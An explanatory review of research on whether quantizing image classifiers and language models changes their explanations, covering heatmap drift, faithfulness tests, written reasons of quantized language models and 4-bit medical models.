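Rabbi and colleagues took five networks pretrained to classify general photographs and fine-tuned them on two small tasks, telling pizza from steak in 1,250 images and bikes from bicycles in 1,000 images from Bangladesh. They then quantized the weights to 8 and 4 bits, leaving the activations in floating point. Their post-training method chooses each neuron's rounded weights to keep the layer's output close to the original. For each image, they compared the quantized model's Grad-CAM and LIME maps with those of the full-precision model.

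| Network | Grad-CAM correlation, INT8 / INT4 | LIME correlation, INT8 / INT4 | LIME top-20% overlap, INT8 / INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 / 0.975 | 0.987 / 0.984 | 0.799 / 0.780 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 / 0.958 | 0.963 / 0.831 | 0.692 / 0.439 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 / 0.715 | 0.825 / 0.556 | 0.432 / 0.235 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 / 0.748 | 0.384 / 0.284 | 0.168 / 0.146 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 / 0.593 | 0.228 / 0.109 | 0.143 / 0.128 |

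DenseNet161's maps stayed almost the same even at 4 bits, but EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps changed almost completely. At 8 bits, their overlap with the full-precision model's maps was 0.143, which means that the two shared about a quarter of their top pixels, when chance alone would give a fifth. At 4 bits, the overlap was barely above chance.

Going from 8 to 4 bits had the largest effect on ResNet18, whose LIME correlation fell from 0.825 to 0.556. It had almost no effect on DenseNet161. In every network, the 8-bit maps were on average closer to the originals than the 4-bit maps.

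These averages can hide large changes in individual heatmaps, which matter to anyone relying on one of them. DenseNet161's Grad-CAM correlation at 8 bits averaged 0.977, but its standard deviation was 0.147. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, a spread that wide requires a few images with very low values. For example, the figures would fit a set in which about 2% of the images had almost no correlation and the rest had a nearly perfect one.

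Rounding may not be the only cause of the changes. DenseNet161's 8-bit LIME maps correlated more strongly with its 4-bit maps (0.994) than with the original model's maps (0.987), and Grad-CAM gave the same ordering. If only rounding mattered, the 8-bit model should be much closer to the original than to the 4-bit model, because a 4-bit step is about 18 times as large as an 8-bit step. Something besides rounding that both conversions had in common may have altered the model slightly.

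The study also does not report how often quantization changed a prediction. Rabbi and colleagues mention a marginal loss of accuracy but give no figures. Their similarity averages include all images, so changed predictions may have lowered some of the averages. In the one EfficientNet-B0 example with published confidence values, confidence dropped from 0.924 to 0.539 at 8 bits, so the prediction nearly changed.

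### How much of the change is LIME's own randomness?

LIME's maps also vary from run to run. Rabbi and colleagues do not report repeat runs or say whether they fixed the random seed, the number that determines which altered copies of the image LIME uses, so it is unclear how much of EfficientNet-B0's low LIME correlation comes from quantization.

Estimates of this repeat-run variation differ between experiments. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) ran LIME repeatedly on 1,735 ImageNet photographs, changing only its random seed. The SSIM between the maps averaged about 0.56 for ResNet-50 and 0.59 for GoogLeNet. In the quantization study, ResNet18 had a LIME SSIM of 0.763 at 8 bits and 0.485 at 4 bits. A change of that size could therefore arise without quantization, although the networks, images and LIME settings differed. EfficientNet-B0's SSIM of 0.195 was much lower than any SSIM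 Bansal and colleagues found from reseeding.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, ran LIME with ten random seeds on 100 ImageNet images. Even with more than 2,000 altered copies per image, the sets of 20 top patches from different runs had an average overlap of only about 0.4. The paper attributes this instability to how LIME weights the copies, giving less weight to those that differ more from the original. Under LIME's default settings for images, a copy with 10 of its 20 patches missing has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Nearly all the copies therefore have almost no effect on the result, and a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero dominates it.

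On the other hand, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, found that default LIME ranked patches similarly over ten runs on 100 images. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings, was 0.889, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.88 between runs. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference between the studies' results, because two rankings can be similar overall and still differ in which patches make the top 20.

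In the quantization study, DenseNet161's LIME maps reached a correlation of 0.987, so either LIME's random draws changed them little or every run used the same seed. The random draws could have a larger effect on other networks' maps. If greying out patches hardly changes a network's output, the true LIME coefficients are close to zero and random errors make up more of the map. This could have happened with MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0.

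Patel (2026) used the missing control in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. Patel kept an income classifier fixed, rounded people's ages to a few values, and compared the change in each explanation with the variation between repeated runs. LIME's attribution to age changed by more than this variation in only two of six conditions. With KernelSHAP, another method based on random sampling, the change exceeded the variation in all six. Patel rounded an input, not the model's weights, but the same control would work for quantization.

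Unlike LIME, Grad-CAM has no random step, so its results are easier to interpret. EfficientNet-B0's Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.670 with the originals at 8 bits and 0.593 at 4 bits. This is good evidence that the conversion changed the maps considerably. The LIME maps changed much more, but it is not clear that this change has the same cause.

### Do earlier studies agree about which networks are fragile?

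*Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2020) first reported the general problem for pruning (removing weights) and distillation (training a small network to imitate a larger one). Two later studies looked at quantization.

Rogers, De La Iglesia and Zebin (2023), in *Evaluating the Use of Interpretable Quantized Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource-Constrained Deployment*, compared four small networks with their 8-bit versions on 50,000 ImageNet images. They made the heatmaps with EigenCAM, which takes the strongest overall pattern in the last layer's activations and needs no gradients. On a grey scale from 0 to 255, the typical difference between the original and 8-bit maps was 29 for ResNet18, 80 for MobileNetV2, 91 for ShuffleNetV2 and 97 for MobileNetV3. Two unrelated maps with evenly spread grey values would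 differ by about 104, so MobileNetV3's maps changed a great deal, even though its accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 73.0%.

However, EigenCAM cannot show that the reasons for a prediction changed, because it does not identify which activations support a particular class. The sign of the pattern it extracts is also arbitrary, so a map can be inverted even when the activations have barely changed. Some of the largest differences may be such inversions. In the 5% of images where the maps differed most, the average difference was between 144 and 167, more than unrelated maps would usually produce.

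Rogers and colleagues concluded that quantized networks can be easier to interpret, partly because the networks' heatmaps located the labelled objects better. The largest improvement was 0.106 percentage points, from 26.790% to 26.896%, which is too small to support that conclusion. Their faithfulness results were mixed. They write that the quantized ResNet18 had a better insertion score, but in their table its score is worse, at 9.244% against 10.464% for the unquantized network.

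Kerkouri and colleagues, in *Quantization Effects on Neural Networks Perception* (2024), used 10,000 ImageNet images and Grad-CAM++, the variant of Grad-CAM. They simulated the rounding of both weights and activations so that they could still compute gradients. These were the average correlations between the 8-bit and the full-precision maps:

| Network | Correlation at 8 bits |
|---|---|
| SqueezeNet-1.0 | 0.89 |
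| VGG-16 | 0.88 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.61 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.56 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.46 |

EfficientNet-B0 was again the most fragile and a VGG network was again among the most stable, even though the data and quantization methods differed. These two results are therefore less likely to be due to chance. The DenseNet results were inconsistent: DenseNet-121 was the second least stable here, while DenseNet161 was the most stable in the newer study.

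This weakens Rabbi and colleagues' advice to prefer DenseNet161 for healthcare and autonomous systems. They attribute its stability to its dense connections, but DenseNet-121 has the same kind of connections. The two versions differ in size, and the studies also differ in the number of classes and whether they quantized the activations, so any of these differences could explain the different results. The proposed explanations for EfficientNet-B0's fragility are also uncertain. One study attributes it to the joint scaling of the model's depth, width and resolution, and the other to its small number of parameters and supposedly simple design. Neither study tested its explanation by changing only the proposed cause.

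Kerkouri and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the most eye-catching object in each photograph. For MobileNetV2, the correlation with the object was 0.40 before and after quantization, even though the maps had changed. Checking that a heatmap still covers the right object can therefore miss such changes. The researchers did not test faithfulness, so their study does not show whether the new maps were worse explanations.

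### Did the explanations become less faithful?

Similarity measures compare heatmaps with each other, whereas deletion and insertion tests compare a heatmap with a model's behaviour. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced both tests in *RISE* (2018).

The deletion test removes pixels in the order of their importance on the map, starting with the most important, and records the model's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. The score is the area under the confidence curve, so lower is better. In this invented example, removing the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest lowers confidence much faster than removing pixels at random:

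| Share of image removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap order | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

The insertion test works in the other direction. It starts with a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a higher score is better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes the insertion score as

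$$\text{InsAUC} = \mathbb{E}_{S}\,[\,s(x^S)\,]$$

where $x^S$ is the image with only the set of pixels $S$ restored, $s$ is the model's score for the class, and the average runs over the growing sets that the heatmap selects.

Rabbi and colleagues applied both tests to their five networks. They replaced deleted pixels with black and always measured confidence in the class the full-precision model had predicted. The gap is the insertion score minus the deletion score, and a larger gap suggests a more faithful map.

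| Network | Grad-CAM gap: full precision / INT8 / INT4 | LIME gap: full precision / INT8 / INT4 |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.368 / 0.368 / 0.364 | 0.110 / 0.097 / 0.092 |
| VGG19 | 0.341 / 0.341 / 0.337 | 0.425 / 0.406 / 0.336 |
| ResNet18 | 0.263 / 0.266 / 0.254 | 0.127 / 0.086 / 0.086 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.312 / 0.332 / 0.293 | 0.056 / 0.153 / 0.125 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.243 / 0.309 / 0.291 | 0.156 / 0.179 / 0.141 |

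The Grad-CAM gaps mostly stayed close to those of the full-precision model, and EfficientNet-B0's grew. The exceptions were mainly under LIME. VGG19's gap fell by about a fifth at 4 bits, from 0.425 to 0.336, and ResNet18's fell by a third at 8 bits. MobileNetV2's gap more than doubled at 8 bits, so by this test its quantized maps were better than the originals.

EfficientNet-B0's LIME gap changed little at 4 bits, but only because both of its scores fell. The insertion score worsened from 0.800 to 0.703, while the deletion score, where lower is better, improved from 0.645 to 0.562. Lower confidence can reduce both scores even if the maps are just as good, because it shrinks the area under both curves. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) warns against directly comparing two models' curves unless their confidence is equally well calibrated. But lower confidence probably doesn't fully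 explain the lower LIME scores, because the same network's insertion score under Grad-CAM rose slightly, from 0.835 to 0.843. The LIME maps probably also became less useful for finding the pixels that restore the prediction.

How much the heatmaps changed did not predict how much faithfulness they lost. At 4 bits, VGG19's LIME maps still had a correlation of 0.831 with the originals, but they lost more of their gap than EfficientNet-B0's, which barely resembled the originals. DenseNet161's LIME maps changed the least, but their gap was small even at full precision. Their deletion score was 0.830, meaning the network remained confident through most of the deletion, so these maps may not have been good explanations to begin with.

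Rabbi and colleagues interpret the steady scores as a sign that quantization hardly changes the features behind the original predictions. This conflicts with their broader conclusion that quantization can substantially change how a model reaches its decisions. The scores are compatible with either view, because two very different maps can score equally well. For example, a photograph of a pizza may contain many regions that are each enough to identify it, so a map that ranks the left half first and one that ranks the right half first could give similar curves.

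When Bansal and colleagues varied LIME's random seed on an unchanged ResNet-50, the heatmaps differed substantially, with an average SSIM of about 0.56. But the deletion score varied by only about 0.03 around an average of 0.18, and the insertion score by about 0.04 around 0.72. A steady score after quantization is therefore weak evidence that the model still relies on the same parts of the image.

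### What deletion and insertion tests can miss

Sundararajan and colleagues object that deletion tests feed the model unnatural images, which may lower its confidence by themselves.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested heatmaps of a breast MRI classifier with several replacements for the deleted patches and showed that the choice can badly distort the result. When they used an artificial black far below the normal range of intensities, Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.347 and a random order had 0.355, so the test barely distinguished a heatmap from chance. When they instead blocked the patches inside the network, with the same model and heatmaps, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order scored 0.512.

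Not every dark replacement has this effect. Using the lowest intensity in each scan gave clearly different scores for Grad-CAM (0.323) and a random order (0.476). Black is an ordinary value in photographs, so the test in the quantization study may have worked better than the extreme version on MRI scans. But Rabbi and colleagues did not include a random order, so it is hard to tell whether it did, or what a gap of 0.056 or 0.110 means. Even a random order could produce a gap, because deletion ends with a black image and insertion starts from a blurred one that may still be recognisable.

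LIME has the same weakness, since it relies on altered images. In an example from Lindl and colleagues, filling the patch of an image that contains a sticking plaster with a plain colour leaves the plaster's outline visible, so the network may still recognise it. None of eight simple ways of filling the patch led LIME to rank the plaster first. When they used a generative model to fill the gaps with plausible background, LIME identified the plaster as the most important part. The distance between altered and real images, on a standard measure based on a network's internal activations, fell from 30.5 to 6.7.

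Quantizing activations could make the problem worse, because an image with large blocks missing may produce values outside the calibrated range, which the model clips. None of these studies tested for such clipping, and it could not have affected Rabbi and colleagues' results, because they quantized only the weights.

A good faithfulness score can also mislead. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd heatmap that outperformed leading methods on existing faithfulness metrics. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that deletion and insertion measure only how the output responds along one particular sequence of altered images, not whether the network processes those images internally as it does the original.

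### When the prediction flips

Rabbi and colleagues also examined images that the full-precision model classified correctly and the quantized model got wrong. For these images, the two models' Grad-CAM maps were often opposite. At 8 bits, the average correlation for each network was between −0.63 and −0.05 on the food images and between −0.36 and −0.11 on the vehicles. The top-20% overlap was generally below 0.12, which is about chance. The 4-bit results were similar. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that the models had switched to different visual evidence.

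A simpler explanation is that the maps may show different classes. Grad-CAM explains one class at a time, so if each map explains the class its own model predicted, one shows the evidence for pizza and the other for steak. Those maps could be opposite even if quantization had changed almost nothing.

Suppose a network classifies images as either pizza or steak, and its evidence for pizza, before Grad-CAM discards negative values, is 0.8 on the left of an image and −0.6 on the right. The pizza map then shows 0.8 and 0. Because evidence against pizza is evidence for steak, the signs reverse for steak, and its map shows 0 and 0.6. The two maps have a correlation of −1 even though they come from the same network and image. The reversal is exact if Grad-CAM explains the class probabilities, which must add up to 1. Grad-CAM usually explains the raw scores instead, which makes the reversal only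 approximate, but training still pushes the two scores in opposite directions.

Rabbi and colleagues do not say which class these maps explain. If both maps explain the same class, the negative correlations are strong evidence that the models relied on different parts of the image. If each map explains its own model's answer, the correlations may reflect little more than the difference in answers. Computing both models' maps for pizza, and then for steak, would settle the question.

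### Does a different heatmap mean a wrong one?

A faithful explanation of a changed model ought to change. Similarity to the original map and faithfulness to the quantized model can therefore combine in four ways:

| | Faithful to the quantized model | Unfaithful to the quantized model |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar to the original map** | The model still relies on the same parts of the image, and the map shows them. | The original map was already wrong, or the method failed to register a change in the model. |
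| **Different from the original map** | The model now relies on other parts of the image, and the map shows them. | Random variation or a faulty calculation changed the map. |

VGG19 at 8 bits is the best candidate for a heatmap that is both similar to the full-precision model's and faithful. Its LIME correlation was 0.963, and its gap of 0.406 was the largest of any quantized model in the study. Evidence about the full-precision model's explanations is likely to hold for a quantized model like this one.

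DenseNet161's LIME maps have a correlation of 0.987 and a small gap, so they may be similar but unfaithful. A developer who checks only for drift will see an excellent result and could easily miss the possible unfaithfulness.

EfficientNet-B0's Grad-CAM maps changed considerably at 8 bits, but they may still be faithful, since their gap rose from 0.243 to 0.309. The quantized model's map could be a correct account of a model that works differently from the original. Rejecting the map because it doesn't match the original would then be a mistake, and showing users the original map instead would be worse.

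If random sampling caused most of the change in EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps, the maps could be both different and unfaithful. Running LIME repeatedly on the full-precision model would show how likely this is. If the maps from those runs also had a correlation of about 0.2, LIME would be too unreliable to explain either version of the network.

None of these studies reports testing whether the full-precision model's heatmap explains the quantized model as well as the quantized model's own heatmap does. Researchers could test this by running deletion and insertion on the quantized model twice, once with each heatmap. If the full-precision heatmap did equally well, it would at least pass the same test as an explanation of the quantized model. If it did clearly worse, the drift between the heatmaps would reflect a real change in what the model relies on.

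## Do quantized language models still give faithful reasons for their answers?

In the few tests available, most quantized language models give written reasons about as faithful as those of the full-precision originals. Some give much less faithful reasons, and this does not always show in their accuracy. The broadest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested six models. Newer studies of medical models found larger losses.

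Because a language model writes its own self-explanations, quantization can change what determines the answer, what the model writes about it, or both.

### How to test a written reason

Researchers cannot directly compare a written reason with the billions of multiplications behind an answer, so they test faithfulness indirectly. Wang and colleagues used two tests for reasons in ordinary language and one for counterfactual examples.

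The biasing-features test adds a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and checks whether the model's reason mentions it. Suppose a model has to say whether chicken soup helps with colds, based on a document stating that nobody has studied this in people. Without a hint, it answers "unknown". When the prompt suggests "true", the model switches to "true" and writes that the soup's ingredients reduce inflammation. The hint changed the answer but the reason doesn't mention it, so the test marks the reason as unfaithful. The score is the share of reasons not marked as unfaithful.

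The score depends both on what the model writes and on how often hints change its answers. A model that never mentions hints would score 90% if hints changed 10% of its answers, and 50% if they changed half. A lower score after quantization may therefore mean only that hints change the model's answers more often.

CC-SHAP needs no hint. It uses SHAP values, which divide the credit for an output among the parts of the input, according to how the output changes when each part is present or absent. The test computes these values once for the answer and once for the written reason, then measures how similar the two sets are on a scale from −1 to 1. This invented example uses cosine similarity:

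| Part of the input | Contribution to the answer | Contribution to reason A | Contribution to reason B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no studies in people" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "chicken soup" | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| "colds" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Similarity to the answer | | 0.98 | 0.38 |

Unlike reason B, reason A depends on the same words as the answer. But a reason with a high score can still be false. For example, a model could rely on "no studies in people" for both its answer and its reason, yet misdescribe how it used those words.

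The model might write a counterfactual example for the soup question by replacing "no studies in people" with "several successful trials". The same model then answers the edited version, and the example counts as faithful if the answer changes as intended. This is a self-consistency test because it checks the model's edit against the model's own answer.

### Small averages and large exceptions

Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion. They quantized only the weights, with three common methods:

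- GPTQ works through the layers and chooses rounded weights that keep the output error small.
- AWQ uses calibration data to find the most influential groups of weights and scales them up before rounding, which protects them.
- The integer method in the software library bitsandbytes keeps unusually large values in 16 bits and rounds the rest.

The models wrote step-by-step reasons on three datasets, eSNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), ECQA (common-sense questions) and HealthFC (checking health claims against a document). They wrote counterfactual examples for eSNLI, news articles and film reviews.

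On average, faithfulness fell by 3.9% for written reasons and 1.5% for counterfactual examples. Automatic measures of text quality fell by up to 4.4%, and human ratings by up to 8.5%. Wang and colleagues call these declines moderate, but they recommend checking explanations separately for each high-stakes use.

Changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the averages. On the biasing-features test, 8.47% of reasons went from faithful to unfaithful after quantization and 4.67% went from unfaithful to faithful, so about one in eight changed.

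The biasing-features score dropped by an average of 3.4 percentage points across 84 combinations of model, method and dataset, but the losses were uneven. The published scores show that one quantized model, Qwen2.5-14B with 4-bit GPTQ, accounts for more than half of the average drop. Without its three results, the average drop would be about 1.6 points.

These are some of the results on HealthFC, with the full-precision score first:

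| Model and 4-bit method | Accuracy | Biasing features | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, integer | 59.43% → 39.43% | 84.30 → 64.00 | 0.745 → 0.749 |
| Llama3-8B, GPTQ | 59.43% → 63.14% | 84.30 → 68.00 | 0.745 → 0.584 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, GPTQ | 45.14% → 36.57% | 94.29 → 49.43 | 0.804 → 0.900 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, GPTQ | 51.43% → 53.42% | 97.71 → 96.57 | 0.826 → 0.817 |

The 4-bit integer version of Llama3-8B lost 20 points of accuracy and 20 points on the biasing-features test. A developer would notice the accuracy loss in an ordinary check and probably reject the model.

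The GPTQ version of Llama3-8B is more worrying. It was more accurate on HealthFC than any other version, including the original, so a developer who chose by accuracy would pick it, but its reasons were less faithful on both tests. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), which is not about quantization, also found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers.

Larger models mostly kept their faithfulness better, and Wang and colleagues suggest using a large quantized model instead of a small full-precision one where faithfulness is critical. But neither a larger model nor more bits guaranteed a smaller loss. On HealthFC, Llama3-70B's score on the biasing-features test fell from 90.86 to 80.29 with 8-bit integers, but only to 89.43 with 4-bit integers.

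Some explanations were poor even before quantization. On the common-sense questions, the full-precision Qwen2.5-7B had a CC-SHAP score of 0.039, so the parts of the input that influenced its answers were almost unrelated to the parts that influenced its reasons. Its biasing-features score on the same dataset was 87.2%. A quantized model can match this baseline and still give unfaithful reasons.

### Was the worst model simply damaged?

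The two tests also gave conflicting results for Qwen2.5-14B with 4-bit GPTQ. On HealthFC, its biasing-features score fell by almost half, while its CC-SHAP score rose from 0.804 to 0.900. On eSNLI, its biasing-features score fell from 90.0 to 41.8, while its CC-SHAP score rose from 0.819 to 0.895.

*Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint by several of the same researchers, suggests that something was wrong with this model. It tested whether models could complete 9,696 simple facts, such as the name of a company's chief executive. The full-precision Qwen2.5-14B got 73.08% right, and the 4-bit GPTQ version got 25.20%. The preprint does not independently confirm the 2026 paper, because the two share the user study and many of the explanation scores. But the recall test is a separate measurement, and both papers used the same published file for this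 model.

The collapse seems to come from a problem with the particular file or the software that ran it, rather than from the model or the method alone. The other quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B recalled at least 70% of the facts, and the 7, 32 and 72 billion parameter models each lost about 3 points or less with 4-bit GPTQ.

The damage also varied by test and by type of fact. A 2026 version of *Through a Compressed Lens* reports that recall of people's mothers fell from 59% to 1% and of chief executives from 58% to 2%, but recall of countries' languages fell only from 96% to 92%. On another test, with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", accuracy barely changed, from 24.72% to 23.29%. On eSNLI, this quantized model's accuracy rose from 69.50% to 78.50%, so testing on eSNLI alone would have missed the damage.

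This model is therefore best treated as a defective product rather than a typical example of 4-bit quantization. It is still relevant because the file came from the model's maker and anyone could have deployed it.

A defect might also explain why the two faithfulness tests disagreed. If the damaged model responded to the same few words when writing both its answers and its reasons, the contributions to each would look alike and CC-SHAP would rise. If its answers had also become unstable, adding a hint would change more of them and the biasing-features score would fall. Neither paper tested this explanation.

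#### Where the facts go missing

To find out where models lose factual knowledge, the researchers scored each neuron's contribution by how much it raised the log-probability of the correct answer. They compared these scores before and after quantization for four types of fact where knowledge had clearly declined. The contributions fell most in the last two layers of Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama3-8B, they fell in the middle-to-late layers and rose in the final ones.

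Errors in early layers did the most damage to the image maps that Chung and colleagues studied. Both findings could be right, because an error may begin early and affect recall only later, where the model retrieves the fact. The networks and measurements were also very different. The neuron analysis did not include Qwen2.5-14B, so it cannot explain that model's collapse.

The two-step prompts show how a lost fact could affect a written reason. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model must first identify the singer as Stevie Wonder. Quantization reduced accuracy on this first step by up to 30%, but on the second by only about 4% on average. A model that gets the first step wrong may write a reason that accurately reflects its reasoning but contains a false fact, which faithfulness tests would not catch.

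Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found less change inside quantized models. They studied six models of up to 7 billion parameters at 8 and 4 bits. The number of "dead" neurons, whose activations stay near zero on every input, hardly changed. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of neurons were dead before quantization and 23.43% at 4 bits. The models' confidence also matched their accuracy about as well as before.

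The number of neurons that contributed most to the answers changed more. Singh and Sajjad used Integrated Gradients to identify these neurons in the first, middle and last blocks of each model. At 4 bits, the total fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B, and the number in its first block fell from 513 to 142. In the smaller Phi-2, the total rose from 966 to 1,104.

Singh and Sajjad conclude that none of these changes is drastic enough to discourage quantization. That may be right for accuracy, but counting neurons does not show whether two versions of a model rely on the same ones. Each could rely on 1,000 neurons with none in common. The tasks also required only one-word answers, so the study provides little evidence about written reasons.

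### Are counterfactual examples safer?

Wang and colleagues suggest that quantization poses less risk to counterfactual examples than to written reasons, because the counterfactuals' faithfulness fell by only 1.5%. The detailed results make this conclusion less certain.

On eSNLI and the news articles, the quantized models' edits changed the answer about as often as the original models' edits, or slightly more often. The edits became less effective only on the film reviews, where the drop was largest for the biggest Qwen model. Edits by the original Qwen2.5-72B changed its answer 93.79% of the time, compared with 81% to 84% for the AWQ and integer versions. This is the opposite of the paper's general finding that smaller models lose more from quantization.

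The GPTQ versions appear to do better on the film reviews, with rates of about 86% to 90%. But in all eight GPTQ versions of the Qwen models, the number of word edits was about equal to the length of the review, while the original Qwen2.5-72B needed about a fifth as many. Rewriting a whole review will often change the answer, but it doesn't show which words mattered. Six of the eight rates are also exactly 90.00%, which suggests a measurement error.

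The results also changed between the two papers. For Qwen2.5-7B on eSNLI, *Through a Compressed Lens* reported that 82.0% of the original model's edits changed the answer, compared with 72.0% to 76.6% of the quantized versions' edits. The 2026 paper gives 64.8% for the original and 65.4% to 68.6% for the quantized versions, so quantization now appears to help. The fluency scores are identical in both papers, which suggests that the text stayed the same and the calculation changed. The measure is so sensitive to how researchers calculate it that a 1.5% difference means little.

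### What did people think of the explanations?

Wang and colleagues asked 48 native English speakers to rate the trustworthiness and coherence of explanations from three Qwen2.5 models on a scale from 1 to 5. They generally preferred the explanations from the full-precision versions of the models. Qwen2.5-7B's written reasons averaged 3.47 for trustworthiness at full precision and between 2.96 and 3.06 after quantization.

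An exception was Qwen2.5-32B, whose reasons raters found slightly more trustworthy after 8-bit GPTQ (3.51) than before (3.41), but much less trustworthy after AWQ (2.55). For counterfactual examples, average trustworthiness across the three models fell from 3.90 to 3.16 in the published ratings, a larger loss than the headline figure of 8.5%. However, each combination of model and quantization method received only about 30 ratings per type of explanation, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance.

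The raters were lay people judging reasons about everyday sentences from eSNLI. In one example from the dataset, they would judge a reason why a choir singing in a church does not tell us whether the ceiling has cracks. No clinician took part and nobody rated the health explanations, so the study cannot show whether a doctor would notice a worse medical reason. The ratings also measure plausibility, not faithfulness. A lower rating could even be useful if it made people more cautious about an unfaithful reason.

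Having language models rate the explanations would be much cheaper than using people. The researchers tested this with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma3-27B on explanations from the same study, but the models' scores did not reliably correlate with the human ratings. For written reasons, the highest correlation was about 0.51, and none was statistically significant. For counterfactual examples, the correlations were weak or negative.

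Some AI judges gave nearly everything top marks, which left almost no room for their scores to show a decline. DeepSeek-R1 rated the trustworthiness of Qwen2.5-72B's reasons between 4.93 and 5.00 at every precision, while people gave the original model 3.38 and the quantized versions 2.92 to 3.21. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judges responded to fluency and length, which quantization may leave intact. The comparison with human ratings used only 12 average scores for each type of explanation, so a moderate correlation could easily have missed statistical significance. Even so, there is no good evidence that these judges can replace human raters.

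### Medical models at 4 bits

The most direct medical evidence concerns whether a model's written reason supports its own answer. Kim, Kim and Goebel (2026), in *When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence*, tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice medical questions. They reduced the weights, activations and stored values for earlier words to 4 bits, which is much harsher than the weight-only quantization in the studies above.

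In one example, a patient with advanced pancreatic cancer has tingling and stabbing pain that morphine does not relieve. The original and quantized models both choose the correct answer, which is to add drugs for nerve pain and increase the morphine. The original model infers nerve pain from the symptoms and their persistence despite morphine. The quantized model adds that the patient's morphine and laxative may have contributed to the nerve pain, which nothing in the case supports.

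To measure this on a larger scale, Kim and colleagues had each model choose an answer and write a reason for it. They removed any direct mention of the answer from the reason, then asked the same model to work out the answer again from the question, the options and the reason. If the reason supports the answer, the model should choose the same option. These are the averages for the four models:

| Dataset | Accuracy, full precision → 4 bits | Same answer as full precision | Reason leads back to the model's own answer |
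|---|---|---|---|
| MedExQA | 50.85% → 47.10% | 80.06% | 88.75% → 85.18% |
| MedExpQA | 31.80% → 36.80% | 48.66% | 90.40% → 56.54% |
| ChallengeClinicalQA | 28.09% → 26.98% | 76.60% | 88.23% → 86.18% |

After quantization, accuracy on MedExpQA rose by 5 points, but the share of reasons that led back to the answer fell by 34 points. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would have thought the models had improved.

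But the quantized models chose a different option from the originals more than half the time, so this is not mainly a case of models giving the same answers for different reasons. The accuracy gain is also weak evidence of improvement, since MedExpQA has only 125 test questions and the originals performed poorly. Full-precision Llama-3 got 24.8% right, not far above guessing.

Unstable answers may also explain part of the drop in support. When Kim and colleagues left out the reason, the quantized models repeated their earlier answer only 39.6% of the time. Including the reason raised this to 56.5%. There is no matching figure for the original models without the reason, so it is unclear how much of the 34-point drop comes from worse reasons.

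Quantized Llama-3 did not always cite the same evidence as the original model, even when their answers matched. To avoid the problem of changed answers, the researchers used only MedExpQA questions on which the versions they compared agreed. They split the original model's reasons into separate clinical claims, and the quantized model's reasons retained about 53% of them. An AI judge decided which claims were retained, and it agreed with human labels on about 81% of a small sample. A missing claim isn't always a fault, because two good reasons can cite different evidence.

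Other medical studies tested only the models' answers. *Quantized Large Language Models in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2025) found negligible performance losses at 8 and 4 bits on eight datasets. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found little change at 8 bits on multiple-choice questions, but mixed results at 4 bits. The medical model BioMistral-7B lost 19.7% of its score on one exam dataset, but its score before quantization was only 21.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing between four options.

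Twagirayezu and Mitra's most alarming result is a 26.8% drop for Qwen2.5-7B in emergency scenarios. They treat it as preliminary. It comes from only 19 cases, and each model graded its own answers, so the quantized model's answers were graded by a quantized model.

### Reasoning models that abandon correct answers

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and a user may read it as the explanation. In the Meta study *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) tested five such models on mathematics, coding and science. Quantizing only the weights to 4 bits did little harm. Harsher quantization made the models less accurate and their working longer.

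The most extreme case was a model with 1.5 billion parameters quantized to 3 bits. On 500 mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its average reasoning grew from about 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. In 139 of its 265 wrong answers, the quantized model had reached the correct answer along the way and then abandoned it, compared with 19 of 72 for the original model.

Such working may contain a sound argument for one answer followed by a different final answer. It could still be faithful, because it may accurately record how the model reached the right answer and then moved away from it. Lotfi and colleagues did not test faithfulness, which would require something like adding a hint and checking whether the working mentions it.

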